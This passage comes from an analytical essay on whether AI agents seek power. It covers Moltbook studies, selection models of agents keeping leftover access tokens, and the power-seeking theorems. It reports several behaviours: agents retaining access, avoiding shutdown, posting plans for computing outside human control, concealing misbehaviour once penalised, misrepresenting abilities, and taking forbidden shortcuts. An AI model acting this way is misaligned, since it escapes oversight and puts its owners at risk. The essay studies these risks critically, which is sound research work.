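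The rules also mattered more than anything the agents did. On 19 October the top four agents had 97.2% of the total score. Six days later, after the platform had changed its taxes, its rewards and how some agents chose their actions, they had 49.4%. The top ten still had over 90%, so most of what the leaders lost went to the next few. Lei and Lei cannot tell which change was responsible, and they did not archive the data behind either figure. The paper discloses that Lei Zhenbing created the platform. Still, whoever runs an agent economy can apparently reshape it within a week.

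Neither study could have detected a shift from people to agents. Every participant was an AI agent, so AI's share of the work or the score was 100% throughout.

### The power-seeking accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post there, comment and vote on each other's posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma. PropensityLabs reported in *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* that 65 accounts that had posted power-seeking content, 0.52% of all authors, had received 64% of all upvotes.

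PropensityLabs, which tests AI models for power-seeking, used a Gemini model to judge the site's 1,000 most upvoted posts. The model flagged 93. Of these, 55 proposed giving agents more authority over the site, and 16 sought resources such as moderator rights or karma. The others concerned self-preservation, less human oversight or hiding from people. One account, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts, including a plan for a shared pool of computing resources outside human control.

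The 64% share of upvotes is much less informative than it looks. Only accounts with very popular posts could be flagged, so the 65 accounts were bound to have many upvotes. Upvotes on Moltbook were also extremely concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes in the site's first 12 days, compared with 0.601 for posts. Any 65 popular accounts, chosen for almost any reason, might have had a similar share.

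Flagged posts received about 1.5 times as many upvotes and twice as many comments as unflagged ones. This suggests that talk of agents taking control has some audience, although one prolific account could explain much of the difference. PropensityLabs also tested whether agents that saw such posts began to write them, and found no sign that they did.

### Whether Moltbook's votes meant anything

Votes should count as influence only if they at least reflect what agents read. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts from 40 days and found almost no relation between a post's features and its upvotes. The correlation with length was 0.063. The correlation with the number of comments was higher, at 0.317, probably because posts with early votes appeared higher on the page, drew comments and then drew more votes.

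That loop is preferential attachment. Price and colleagues suspected something similar when they found that accounts that joined early had many more upvotes. But older accounts had more time to collect upvotes, and the comparison did not correct for this.

Some of the karma seems to have come from outside the loop. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the account with the most karma in their data had 235,000 points and had written four posts, and they conclude that such accounts received their karma from an external source. Security researchers had already found one way this could happen. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a database that anyone on the internet could read and alter until the site's operators closed the gap on 1 February, and warns that votes and karma from that period are in doubt. One account in the exposed data had 502,223 karma points and 18 followers.

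The agents mostly followed instructions from Moltbook. Their software fetched a list of steps from the site about every 30 minutes and carried them out. The list included commenting but not upvoting, which Zerhoudi and colleagues think explains why 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. If agents vote only when instructed to, their votes are weak evidence of what they favour.

### How much of Moltbook people steered

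People were also more involved than the site's description suggested. Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that anyone could post while posing as an agent. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that even when no person was posting, owners wrote the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that announced a plan to rule the site may have done so because its owner asked it to.

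Estimates of how much people directly steer agents vary widely. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to detect steering. Agents following their software's schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person stepping in would disturb that pattern. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear.

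Li used an outage to check this. The site was offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the authors who appeared in the first six hours after it came back, compared with 36.9% overall. Li also traced six viral themes, and none had clearly started with an autonomous agent.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a far lower estimate, based on posting patterns and profiles, that people steered 15% to 20% of active posters. Irregular timing may not be a reliable sign of a person, either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running. They took it as a sign of automated scripts, because the busiest account typically acted again after about a hundredth of a second. A person can't type that fast, but may well have written the script and decided when to run it.

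The 65 flagged accounts could include many agents acting on their own or hardly any. Without knowing which, nobody can use the accounts' popularity to show that power-seeking agents gain influence.

Any influence the agents gained probably did not last long. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that the number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week and then fell by more than 90%. Karma is of little use once the audience has left, so the removal rate for reputation can rise suddenly even if nobody takes any karma away.

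### Who owns what agents earn

The calculations above count a dollar as AI's if an AI system holds it. But AI systems are not currently legal persons, so an agent cannot own a bank account or keep a profit in its own name. What it earns generally belongs to its principal or to the company that operates it. *How to Count AIs* proposes creating companies for AI agents, which would change this.

Ownership can shift a great deal even when AI systems own nothing. In Wossnig's simulation, all income from AI goes to households, governments or foreign owners. A country that imports its AI pays about an eighth of its output in licence fees, and foreign owners gradually acquire about 70% of its capital.

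Owners also affect how fast an agent's holdings compound. If an agent earns 20% a year and its owner withdraws nine tenths of the profit, its holdings grow by only 2% a year. If the owner leaves the profit in place, the holdings grow by the full 20%, but that growth reflects the owner's decision at least as much as any inclination in the agent.

Legal ownership protects people only if they can enforce it. A bank can return money to the account's owner whatever the agent does, but whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 addresses for the cryptocurrency Ethereum on Moltbook, and confirmed past transactions for 3,529 of them. An address doesn't show who has the key. If only the agent has it, the owner may have a valid legal claim and no way to collect, but if a person has a copy, the money is as easy to take back as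 any other.

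## How selection could strengthen the tendency

In the stock formula, a task leaves a surplus with the same probability every year. That probability could rise if people more often use, copy or imitate the agents that keep more access. The average agent would then become more inclined to keep access, even if no individual agent changed.

### The Price equation

George Price, a population geneticist, published a general formula for such changes in 1970. The change in a population's average trait is the covariance between the trait and success, plus whatever changes in transmission from one generation to the next. In symbols:

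Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an agent has, and w is how many successors it leaves. Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and its successors. A bar marks an average, and E is the average over all agents. Dividing by w̄ expresses the number of successors relative to the average. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more successors.

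Suppose an agent comes in two variants, and one of them keeps extra access and so finishes more tasks. Let z be 1 for these keepers and 0 for the rest, so the average of z is the keepers' share, q. In each round of adoption, companies choose which agents to run, and keepers gain 2% more copies per agent than the rest. The covariance between z and copies per agent is then 0.02 × q(1 − q). If keepers start at 1%, their share rises to only about 1.02% in the first round, but the ratio of keepers to other agents grows by 2% every round.

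| Advantage per round | Share after 6 rounds | Rounds to go from 1% to half | Time, at one round a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | About 232 | 19 years |
| 10% | 1.8% | About 48 | 4 years |

If surplus credentials come only from agents that keep them, increasing those agents' share of the population from 1% to half would make the number of surplus credentials level off at 50 times as many, even if the total number of agents stayed the same.

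The second term can cancel this. Suppose the keepers have a 2% advantage and retraining removes the habit from 1% of their copies each round. Their share then levels off at about 49%. If retraining removes the habit from 2% of the copies instead, it never spreads. To cancel a 10% advantage, retraining has to correct just over 9% of the copies each round. But training can also spread the habit by giving it to agents that lacked it.

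The equation holds for any population, so it cannot show whether keeping access helps an agent spread. That depends on how people choose agents and what they notice about them.

### Why selection might favour the tendency

The fullest argument that it would comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

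1. Variation: agents differ. Developers build different ones, and users adapt them to their own work. One company may tell its agent not to break the law, and another only not to get caught.
2. Retention: later agents resemble earlier ones. This does not require exact copying, since developers also reuse training data and imitate their rivals' successful products.
3. Differential success: some variants spread more than others. Useful agents spread, but so do agents that only appear useful or that are hard to switch off.

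Hendrycks illustrates the last point with two AI systems. One is easy to deactivate, and the other is so closely tied into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance, so people are more likely to remove the first. A system with more influence and resources can also achieve more for its creator, which encourages others to adopt it.

If the conditions hold, some selection will occur. Hendrycks argues that selection usually produces selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between countries could make selection strong enough to overcome safety measures. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. Even an agent that rarely misbehaves has an advantage if it can break a rule in the few situations where doing so helps it and nobody finds out. Hendrycks also considers an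 agent whose selfish tendencies are slight at release but grow stronger because they help with its other goals.

The step from selfishness to power-seeking is weaker. Hendrycks grants in an appendix that gathering power can make an agent less successful, and gives the example of elephants, which evolve to be smaller where they have no predators. Similarly, owners pay for surplus computing time, so an AI agent that hoards it may lose out to a cheaper one. A leftover access token costs the owner nothing until somebody misuses it. Selection could therefore favour agents that keep access but work against those that hoard resources.

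Selection can also happen before an agent reaches any customer. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) points out that training tests a vast number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence would score well too, because a good score is a way to gain influence.

Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. One reason to expect them is instrumental convergence, since influence is useful for a much wider range of goals than the one the developers intended. Training modifies successful policies gradually, which offers some reassurance, because a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Once it was that sophisticated, however, a little more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a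 slightly better grasp of the intended goal.

This argument requires a system that understands how good performance leads to influence, but it doesn't require competition between companies. Agents that leave tokens behind don't need that understanding, since their habit can spread just because people prefer the agents that have it.

### Whether developers act as breeders

Developers choose which systems to train further and release, so the process looks more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that follows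 only if selection is blind.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, and even inclined to flatter its users. That may be true, but an agent that flatters its user can still leave an access token active.

Boudry and Friederich also note that engineers often replace a design outright. In Price's terms, most of the change then happens in transmission. If a new model replaced every agent after six monthly rounds, a 2% advantage would have raised the keepers' share from 1% to only 1.1%. Selection would then start again from whatever share the new model had.

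Hendrycks had already considered the comparison with breeding and replied that developers mostly select for traits that keep them competitive. A developer that removes a selfish but useful trait may lose customers to one that leaves it in. People may also come to depend on an agent so heavily that they cannot withdraw it.

How selection affects slight tendencies depends largely on whether developers can see them. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark about selective breeding that man can act "only on external and visible characters". A leftover access token does not show in the result of a task. Developers who test only whether the database works again will select agents that are good at repairs, and those agents may or may not clean up after themselves. When Yang and colleagues measured and penalised the early use of broad tools, the rate of such use in one model fell by more than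 half.

Penalties can also teach agents to hide what they do. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it. Christiano had warned that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence.

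Boudry and Friederich object that an agent must be selfish before it has a reason to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arises. They add that a truly Darwinian build-up would take many generations, and that developers would have to fail to respond during that time. The first point is sound, but the experiment suggests that concealment can arise within a single training run.

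Both sides, including Boudry and Friederich, accept that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision could evolve to be selfish and dominant, and that this would be a grave danger. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and absolute. Boudry thinks ecosystem scenarios are not close (*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Quillette, 2026).

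### Whether buyers punish overreach

Products can become safer even when companies compete. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

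Buyers of AI agents learn less about failures than buyers of aircraft do. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a company may never learn that its agent left an access token behind, or may not connect the token with a theft a year later. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI's many uses and its opacity make it harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, but they see no reason why this should favour selfish systems in particular. They may be right about a drive to dominate, but a habit such as leaving tokens behind could spread without that drive if it saves work and goes unnoticed.

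Buyers may not stop overreach if they punish it only occasionally. Brennan and colleagues model copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two choices, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations. A population that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The population that grows fastest in the long run chooses the task, and so breaks the rule, 80% of the time. The rate of rule-breaking that maximizes long-run growth is zero only if the environment never rewards breaking the rule.

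That result depends on copies either reproducing or disappearing entirely, and Brennan and colleagues note that the best mix can change under other assumptions. With milder rewards, occasional punishment can be enough to make the habit slowly die out. If keepers gain 2% on the others in each of four rounds and lose 10% in the fifth, the ratio of keepers to others shrinks by about 2.6% every five rounds.

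*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models people who can favour AI systems that have benefited them, for example by restoring those systems first after a failure. This can make helpful behaviour spread even if the systems lose something by it. But evaluating systems takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, people do better by leaving the work to others. A company that audits its agents' tokens may likewise protect its customers and suppliers at its own expense.

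The size of the penalty matters too. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, penalties favour real compliance only within a certain range. Weak penalties do not discourage the behaviour, and very strong ones can make evasion or the appearance of compliance more attractive. These results come from a model, which does not measure how strict actual buyers are.

### Whether there is enough variation

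If a few models serve most uses, agents differ little, so selection has less effect. In the example, the covariance is proportional to q(1 − q), which is zero when all agents are keepers or none are. Fewer models might also be easier to correct. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each. But a single release of a dominant model could give most agents the tendency at once, without any selection.

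Agents that share a model can still differ a great deal. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only their standing instructions differed. Groups of 20 agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and earned money for each answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that had a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. No agent knew the payment rules or received any feedback.

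In one market, wrong answers led to fines, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid for every token they produced. Their output fell from 309 tokens per problem to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from a single founder. In a third condition, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy did not fall, so rewording alone does not explain the drop.

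Although nobody had paid agents to be wrong, accuracy fell because selection favoured agents that wrote less, and those agents also reasoned less. A tendency to keep access could spread in the same way. Returning a credential takes an extra step, so a market that charges for each step might favour agents that skip it, even if no buyer wants agents to keep credentials. Gathering extra access also takes steps, so the same market might discourage that. Pilgrim and colleagues tested neither possibility, but they could do so with the same set-up if each task came with a credential to return.

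Other experiments show more directly that misconduct can be rewarded. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. In a 2025 study by El and Zou, models trained to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting became more harmful. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models trained to exploit coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks.

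These studies concern deception, harmful content and cheating, so they are only indirect evidence about access and resources. They do show that buyers or trainers can spread unwanted conduct through what they reward. In the market that fined wrong answers, the same process worked in buyers' favour, but the researchers could check every answer, and a buyer can rarely check every permission an agent has kept.

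## What the power-seeking theorems prove about one agent

Selection can spread a tendency to seek power only if some agents already have it. In trying to show why agents might have it, computer scientists have proved that most of the goals an agent could have would give it a reason to keep its options open. Philosophers call these results power-seeking theorems, but the results prove less about agents than that name suggests.

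### States, actions and rewards

The theorems about POWER treat the agent's world as a Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. Every state has a reward, a number that measures how good the state is according to the agent's goal. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

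Future rewards count for less the further away they are. If the discount rate, γ (gamma), is 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 90% of its full value and a reward ten steps ahead for 35%. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy earns the largest possible total of discounted rewards.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its theory with a small world that one can picture as a robot in a corridor. The robot can switch itself off for good, or go into one of two rooms and never come out. Each room has two spots. In the right room, the robot can stay at either spot or move back and forth. In the left room, it can stay at only one, and if it visits the other, it has to return on the next step.

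### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they take many reward functions, each representing a goal, and calculate how well the agent could do from s under each one if it acted optimally. POWER is the average of these results, after two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

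V* is the largest discounted total reward the agent can earn from s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Otherwise, the measure would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Once the robot is off, it collects the same reward at every step, so its POWER is 1/2, the average reward. From either spot on the right, it can settle at the one with the higher reward, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. At the spot on the left where it can stay, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is lower than on the right because, when the other left spot has the higher reward,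 the robot can be there only every second step.

The same arithmetic shows that each extra option adds less POWER than the one before. An agent that can move to any of n states in one step, and stay there, has a POWER of n/(n + 1). A second option raises this from 0.5 to 0.67, but a 101st raises it by only 0.0001. An agent that already has broad access would therefore gain very little POWER from one more access token, unless the token gave access to something much better than what it already had.

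POWER also assumes that the agent can find the optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that someone choosing lottery numbers has a winning policy available, but nobody would call this person powerful. They therefore define another version of POWER, based on the policy the agent would actually follow. In a world with five final states and random rewards, an agent that knows nothing about the world scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. An agent can therefore gain this kind of power just by learning, and it gains none from a token it doesn't know how to use.

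### Why most goals favour more options

POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged. If all of them rewarded only being switched off, the off state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider all the permutations of a reward function, which assign the same rewards to the states in different orders. The set of these permutations is the function's orbit. One option is better than another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations favour the first as favour the second.

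Going right is better than going left in this sense. If some rewards make going left strictly better, then swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right strictly better, because the right now offers everything that made the left attractive. Different rewards remain different after the swap, so each permutation that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and those favouring left can never be a majority.

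This argument works only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, apart from the names of the states. Such copies are hard to find if every step along the way has to match, so the paper's main theorem concerns agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For these agents, only the destinations have to match. A destination is a state where the agent can remain for ever, or a pattern of states it can repeat for ever. If one set of destinations contains a copy of another, and neither shares any states with the remaining destinations that could be best for some goal, then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set.

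Shutdown is a single destination, so when there are several others, one of those is the best choice for most reward functions. With random rewards and no discounting, the right-hand room is best for 47% of the robot's reward functions, the left-hand room for 29% and switching off for 24%. The same theorem applies to any other single resting place, such as a spot in the middle of a room. But an agent can pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, whereas it has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else, because it can't come back.

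The action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal with probability 2/3, because for most goals the route to more POWER is a detour.

The theorems apply to a single optimal agent that can see the full state of a finite world. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved this. They also do not establish when an agent that seeks POWER would take power away from others.

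### Agents that do not optimize

Real agents are rarely optimal. Most are weak optimizers, which only partly or unreliably choose what best serves their goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a similar result without assuming optimality.

They consider any decision rule with adjustable settings, such as the utility of each outcome. The rule favours a set of outcomes, A, over another set, B, if it is more likely to pick something from A than from B. It is retargetable from A to B if changing the settings can redirect its choice. More exactly, it is retargetable n times over if there are n permutations of the settings that meet three conditions:

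1. Each permutation turns any settings that favour A into settings that favour B.
2. The new settings are among those the rule can have.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same settings, even from different starting points.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that, under these conditions, at least n times as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A. Their proof starts with the k settings in an orbit that favour A. Each of the n permutations turns these into k settings that favour B, because a permutation never turns two different settings into the same one. By the third condition, the n resulting groups do not overlap, so together they contain nk different settings that favour B.

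A rule that always picks A regardless of its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. The same would be true of an agent that returned its access after every task, whatever its goal.

### The Pac-Man example

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theorem with Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. In their simplified version, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left. If he goes right, he stays alive and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. A therefore contains one outcome, death, and B contains two. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned, one to each outcome, in six ways. If death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with either fruit's makes an optimal agent stay alive, so n is 2.

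An optimal agent picks the outcome with the highest utility. A Boltzmann agent usually but not always picks better outcomes. It chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and T, the temperature, determines how random the choice is. A satisficing agent picks at random among all outcomes that are good enough. The table gives the probability that each agent stays alive, with a temperature of 1 for the Boltzmann agent and a threshold of 3 for the satisficing one. The last column is for an agent that picks at random among all three outcomes.

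| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Optimal | Boltzmann | Satisficing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Average | | | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

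The optimal and Boltzmann agents favour staying alive in four of the six cases and death in two, which is the minimum ratio the theorem guarantees. The satisficing agent favours staying alive in two cases and is evenly split in the other four. The theorem holds for this agent too, because it never favours death. The random agent favours staying alive in all six cases, so by this count it has the strongest tendency.

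### What the two-thirds measures

All four averages are 2/3 because none of these agents treats any outcome specially. Across the six assignments, every outcome has each of the three utilities equally often, so each agent picks each outcome a third of the time on average, and Pac-Man is alive in two of the three. An agent that tries to get the worst outcome it can, another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, also averages 2/3. With 999 ways to stay alive and one way to die, all of these agents would survive 99.9% of the time on average.

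The theorem therefore counts options and does not measure how hard an agent pursues power. Testing whether the agent still chooses to survive when staying alive lowers its utility would come closer to measuring that. Suppose that staying alive lowers utility by 6 units. The optimal agent now survives in only two of the six cases, when death has a utility of 0. In the other four, death has a utility of at least 5, while staying alive has a utility of at most 4. The random agent still survives two times in three, and an agent determined to live regardless of the penalty would survive every time. The penalty also breaks the symmetry between the outcomes, so the theorem no longer applies to the optimal agent.

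Picking an outcome at random differs from acting at random because the agent must be able to get wherever its settings direct it. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel randomly. They illustrate the requirement with another video game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the first room, so no change in its rewards could direct it to another room. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far better and can probably pursue many more goals. Turner and Tadepalli infer that more capable training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and that agents trained with them will eventually tend to seek power.

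The strength of the tendency also depends on which goals count as possible. If any screen in Montezuma's Revenge can have any reward, leaving the first room is best for the vast majority of reward functions, because the player can see far more different screens outside it. When rewards depend only on the items the player has collected, Turner and Tadepalli argue only that, for an algorithm that can explore four rooms, at least as many reward settings favour leaving as favour staying. People usually want an agent to achieve one of a few recognisable things, which is more like the second case than the first.

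### Whether real goals resemble random ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not choose goals at random, but say it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. A trained agent also may not pursue its reward at all. Turner has since argued that rewards shape what an agent learns to do without necessarily becoming its goal.

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the theory to trained agents. They assumed that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received, though those rewards don't determine how it values situations it has never met. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent that can avoid shutdown in a new situation is likely to do so. Requiring goals to fit the training narrows the range of possible goals, but the result still depends on how likely each remaining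 goal is.

Thorstad objects to the whole method of counting permutations, because an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that does not show that this person could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most rearrangements favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, the fact that most permutations of an agent's goal favour avoiding shutdown does not show that training nearly gave it one of those goals.

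Thorstad also argues that capable agents will understand why some goals have limits. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model can understand a limit and still cross it. In the workplace test described earlier, agents that took the forbidden shortcut had often first opened the document that set out the limit.

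Thorstad also objects to what counts as a separate option. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the Pac-Man example, four different game-over screens would be enough if they were treated as separate outcomes, because Pac-Man would then stay alive in only two outcomes out of six.

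Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would go to Dreamland, developers could make them harmless by offering it to them. If agents would instead see that its states are all much alike and treat it as another form of shutdown, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. Defenders of the theorem could accept the second point and count only differences that goals are likely to concern, such as whether a task gets done or how much money someone has. An agent that has been shut down can affect few of these. This reply is plausible, but it replaces a mathematical count with a judgement about which goals agents are likely to have.

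### From keeping options open to disempowering people

An agent that likes to keep its options open may not want to rule over anyone. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that many of the theorems concern options and shutdown, while a case for catastrophe needs agents to pursue power to an extreme. He calls this problem premise shifting. POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might want it for a purpose such as saving whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

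Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, reaches a similar conclusion without using Markov decision processes. Gallow finds that random desires would bias a rational agent towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards keeping present desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

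The bias towards having more choices later comes closest to power-seeking, but it does not clearly favour taking power from people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a state can seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people elsewhere. AI systems might likewise want some power, but not enough to wipe out humanity for it.

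An older theorem does account for the strength of an agent's concern. Thorstad describes a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent can take resources from one to use in another. Suppose events in one region can change the agent's utility by at most c. If the agent can gain more than c overall by taking resources from that region and using them elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes some of them. An agent that is indifferent to the region, for which c is zero, takes resources for any gain.

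Thorstad finds this result unsurprising, because people who don't care about coffee beans grind them up every morning. Whether it is worrying depends on how much the agent cares about the region where people live, which the agent's designers set. If they make it care a great deal, the same theorem could imply that it moves resources to people. But this result is closer to the case of leftover tokens than the shutdown results are, since it shows that a small gain can be enough to make an agent take something when it gives no weight to the loss. Even an agent that gives full weight to human survival could give none to whether an old token gets cancelled.

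### Tarsney's ways of comparing power

All these arguments need a way to compare how much power two choices offer. Tarsney defines power using a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each plan an agent can follow through the tree gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. A position gives the agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. This definition doesn't require rewards at every step or a discount rate.

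The agent's utilities are random, subject to three conditions. No outcome is more likely than another to get a given utility, no utilities are ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares which outcome occurs. If two choices are equally good, the agent picks between them at random. "Wider range" can then mean several things:

| Relation | When one position offers more power than another | How often a random agent picks it |
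|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the other's lotteries and at least one more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost always |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once some outcomes exchange labels | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once some outcomes exchange labels | More than half the time |

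Permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee that an agent is more likely to take the option that offers more choice. One of Tarsney's examples has three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Compared with going up, both lotteries move probability from the first outcome to the second. An agent therefore goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, so each direction is equally likely.

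Gallow has objected that power is trivially useful under some definitions, such as the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results go further, because they imply that an agent that can gain power in the interiority sense will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Under mild idealisations, staying alive and gathering information also count as gains in power on his definitions, which supports two items on Bostrom's list of intermediate aims.

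Tarsney also considers agents that dislike power-seeking in itself. No form of power could then be almost certain to attract every agent, because some might be very strongly averse to it. But he suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's values should consider it no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. On average, such agents might still lean towards more power.

The larger difficulty is that many choices have no more powerful option on any of these definitions. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could correctly predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares a position where the agent can rule out one outcome with one where it can make one outcome more likely. With ten outcomes, these could work as follows:

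| | Rule out one outcome; the other nine are equally likely | Raise one outcome to 3/12; the other nine have 1/12 each |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | Expected utility 1 | Expected utility 0.92 |
| Hard to please agent: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | Expected utility 0.11 | Expected utility 0.25 |

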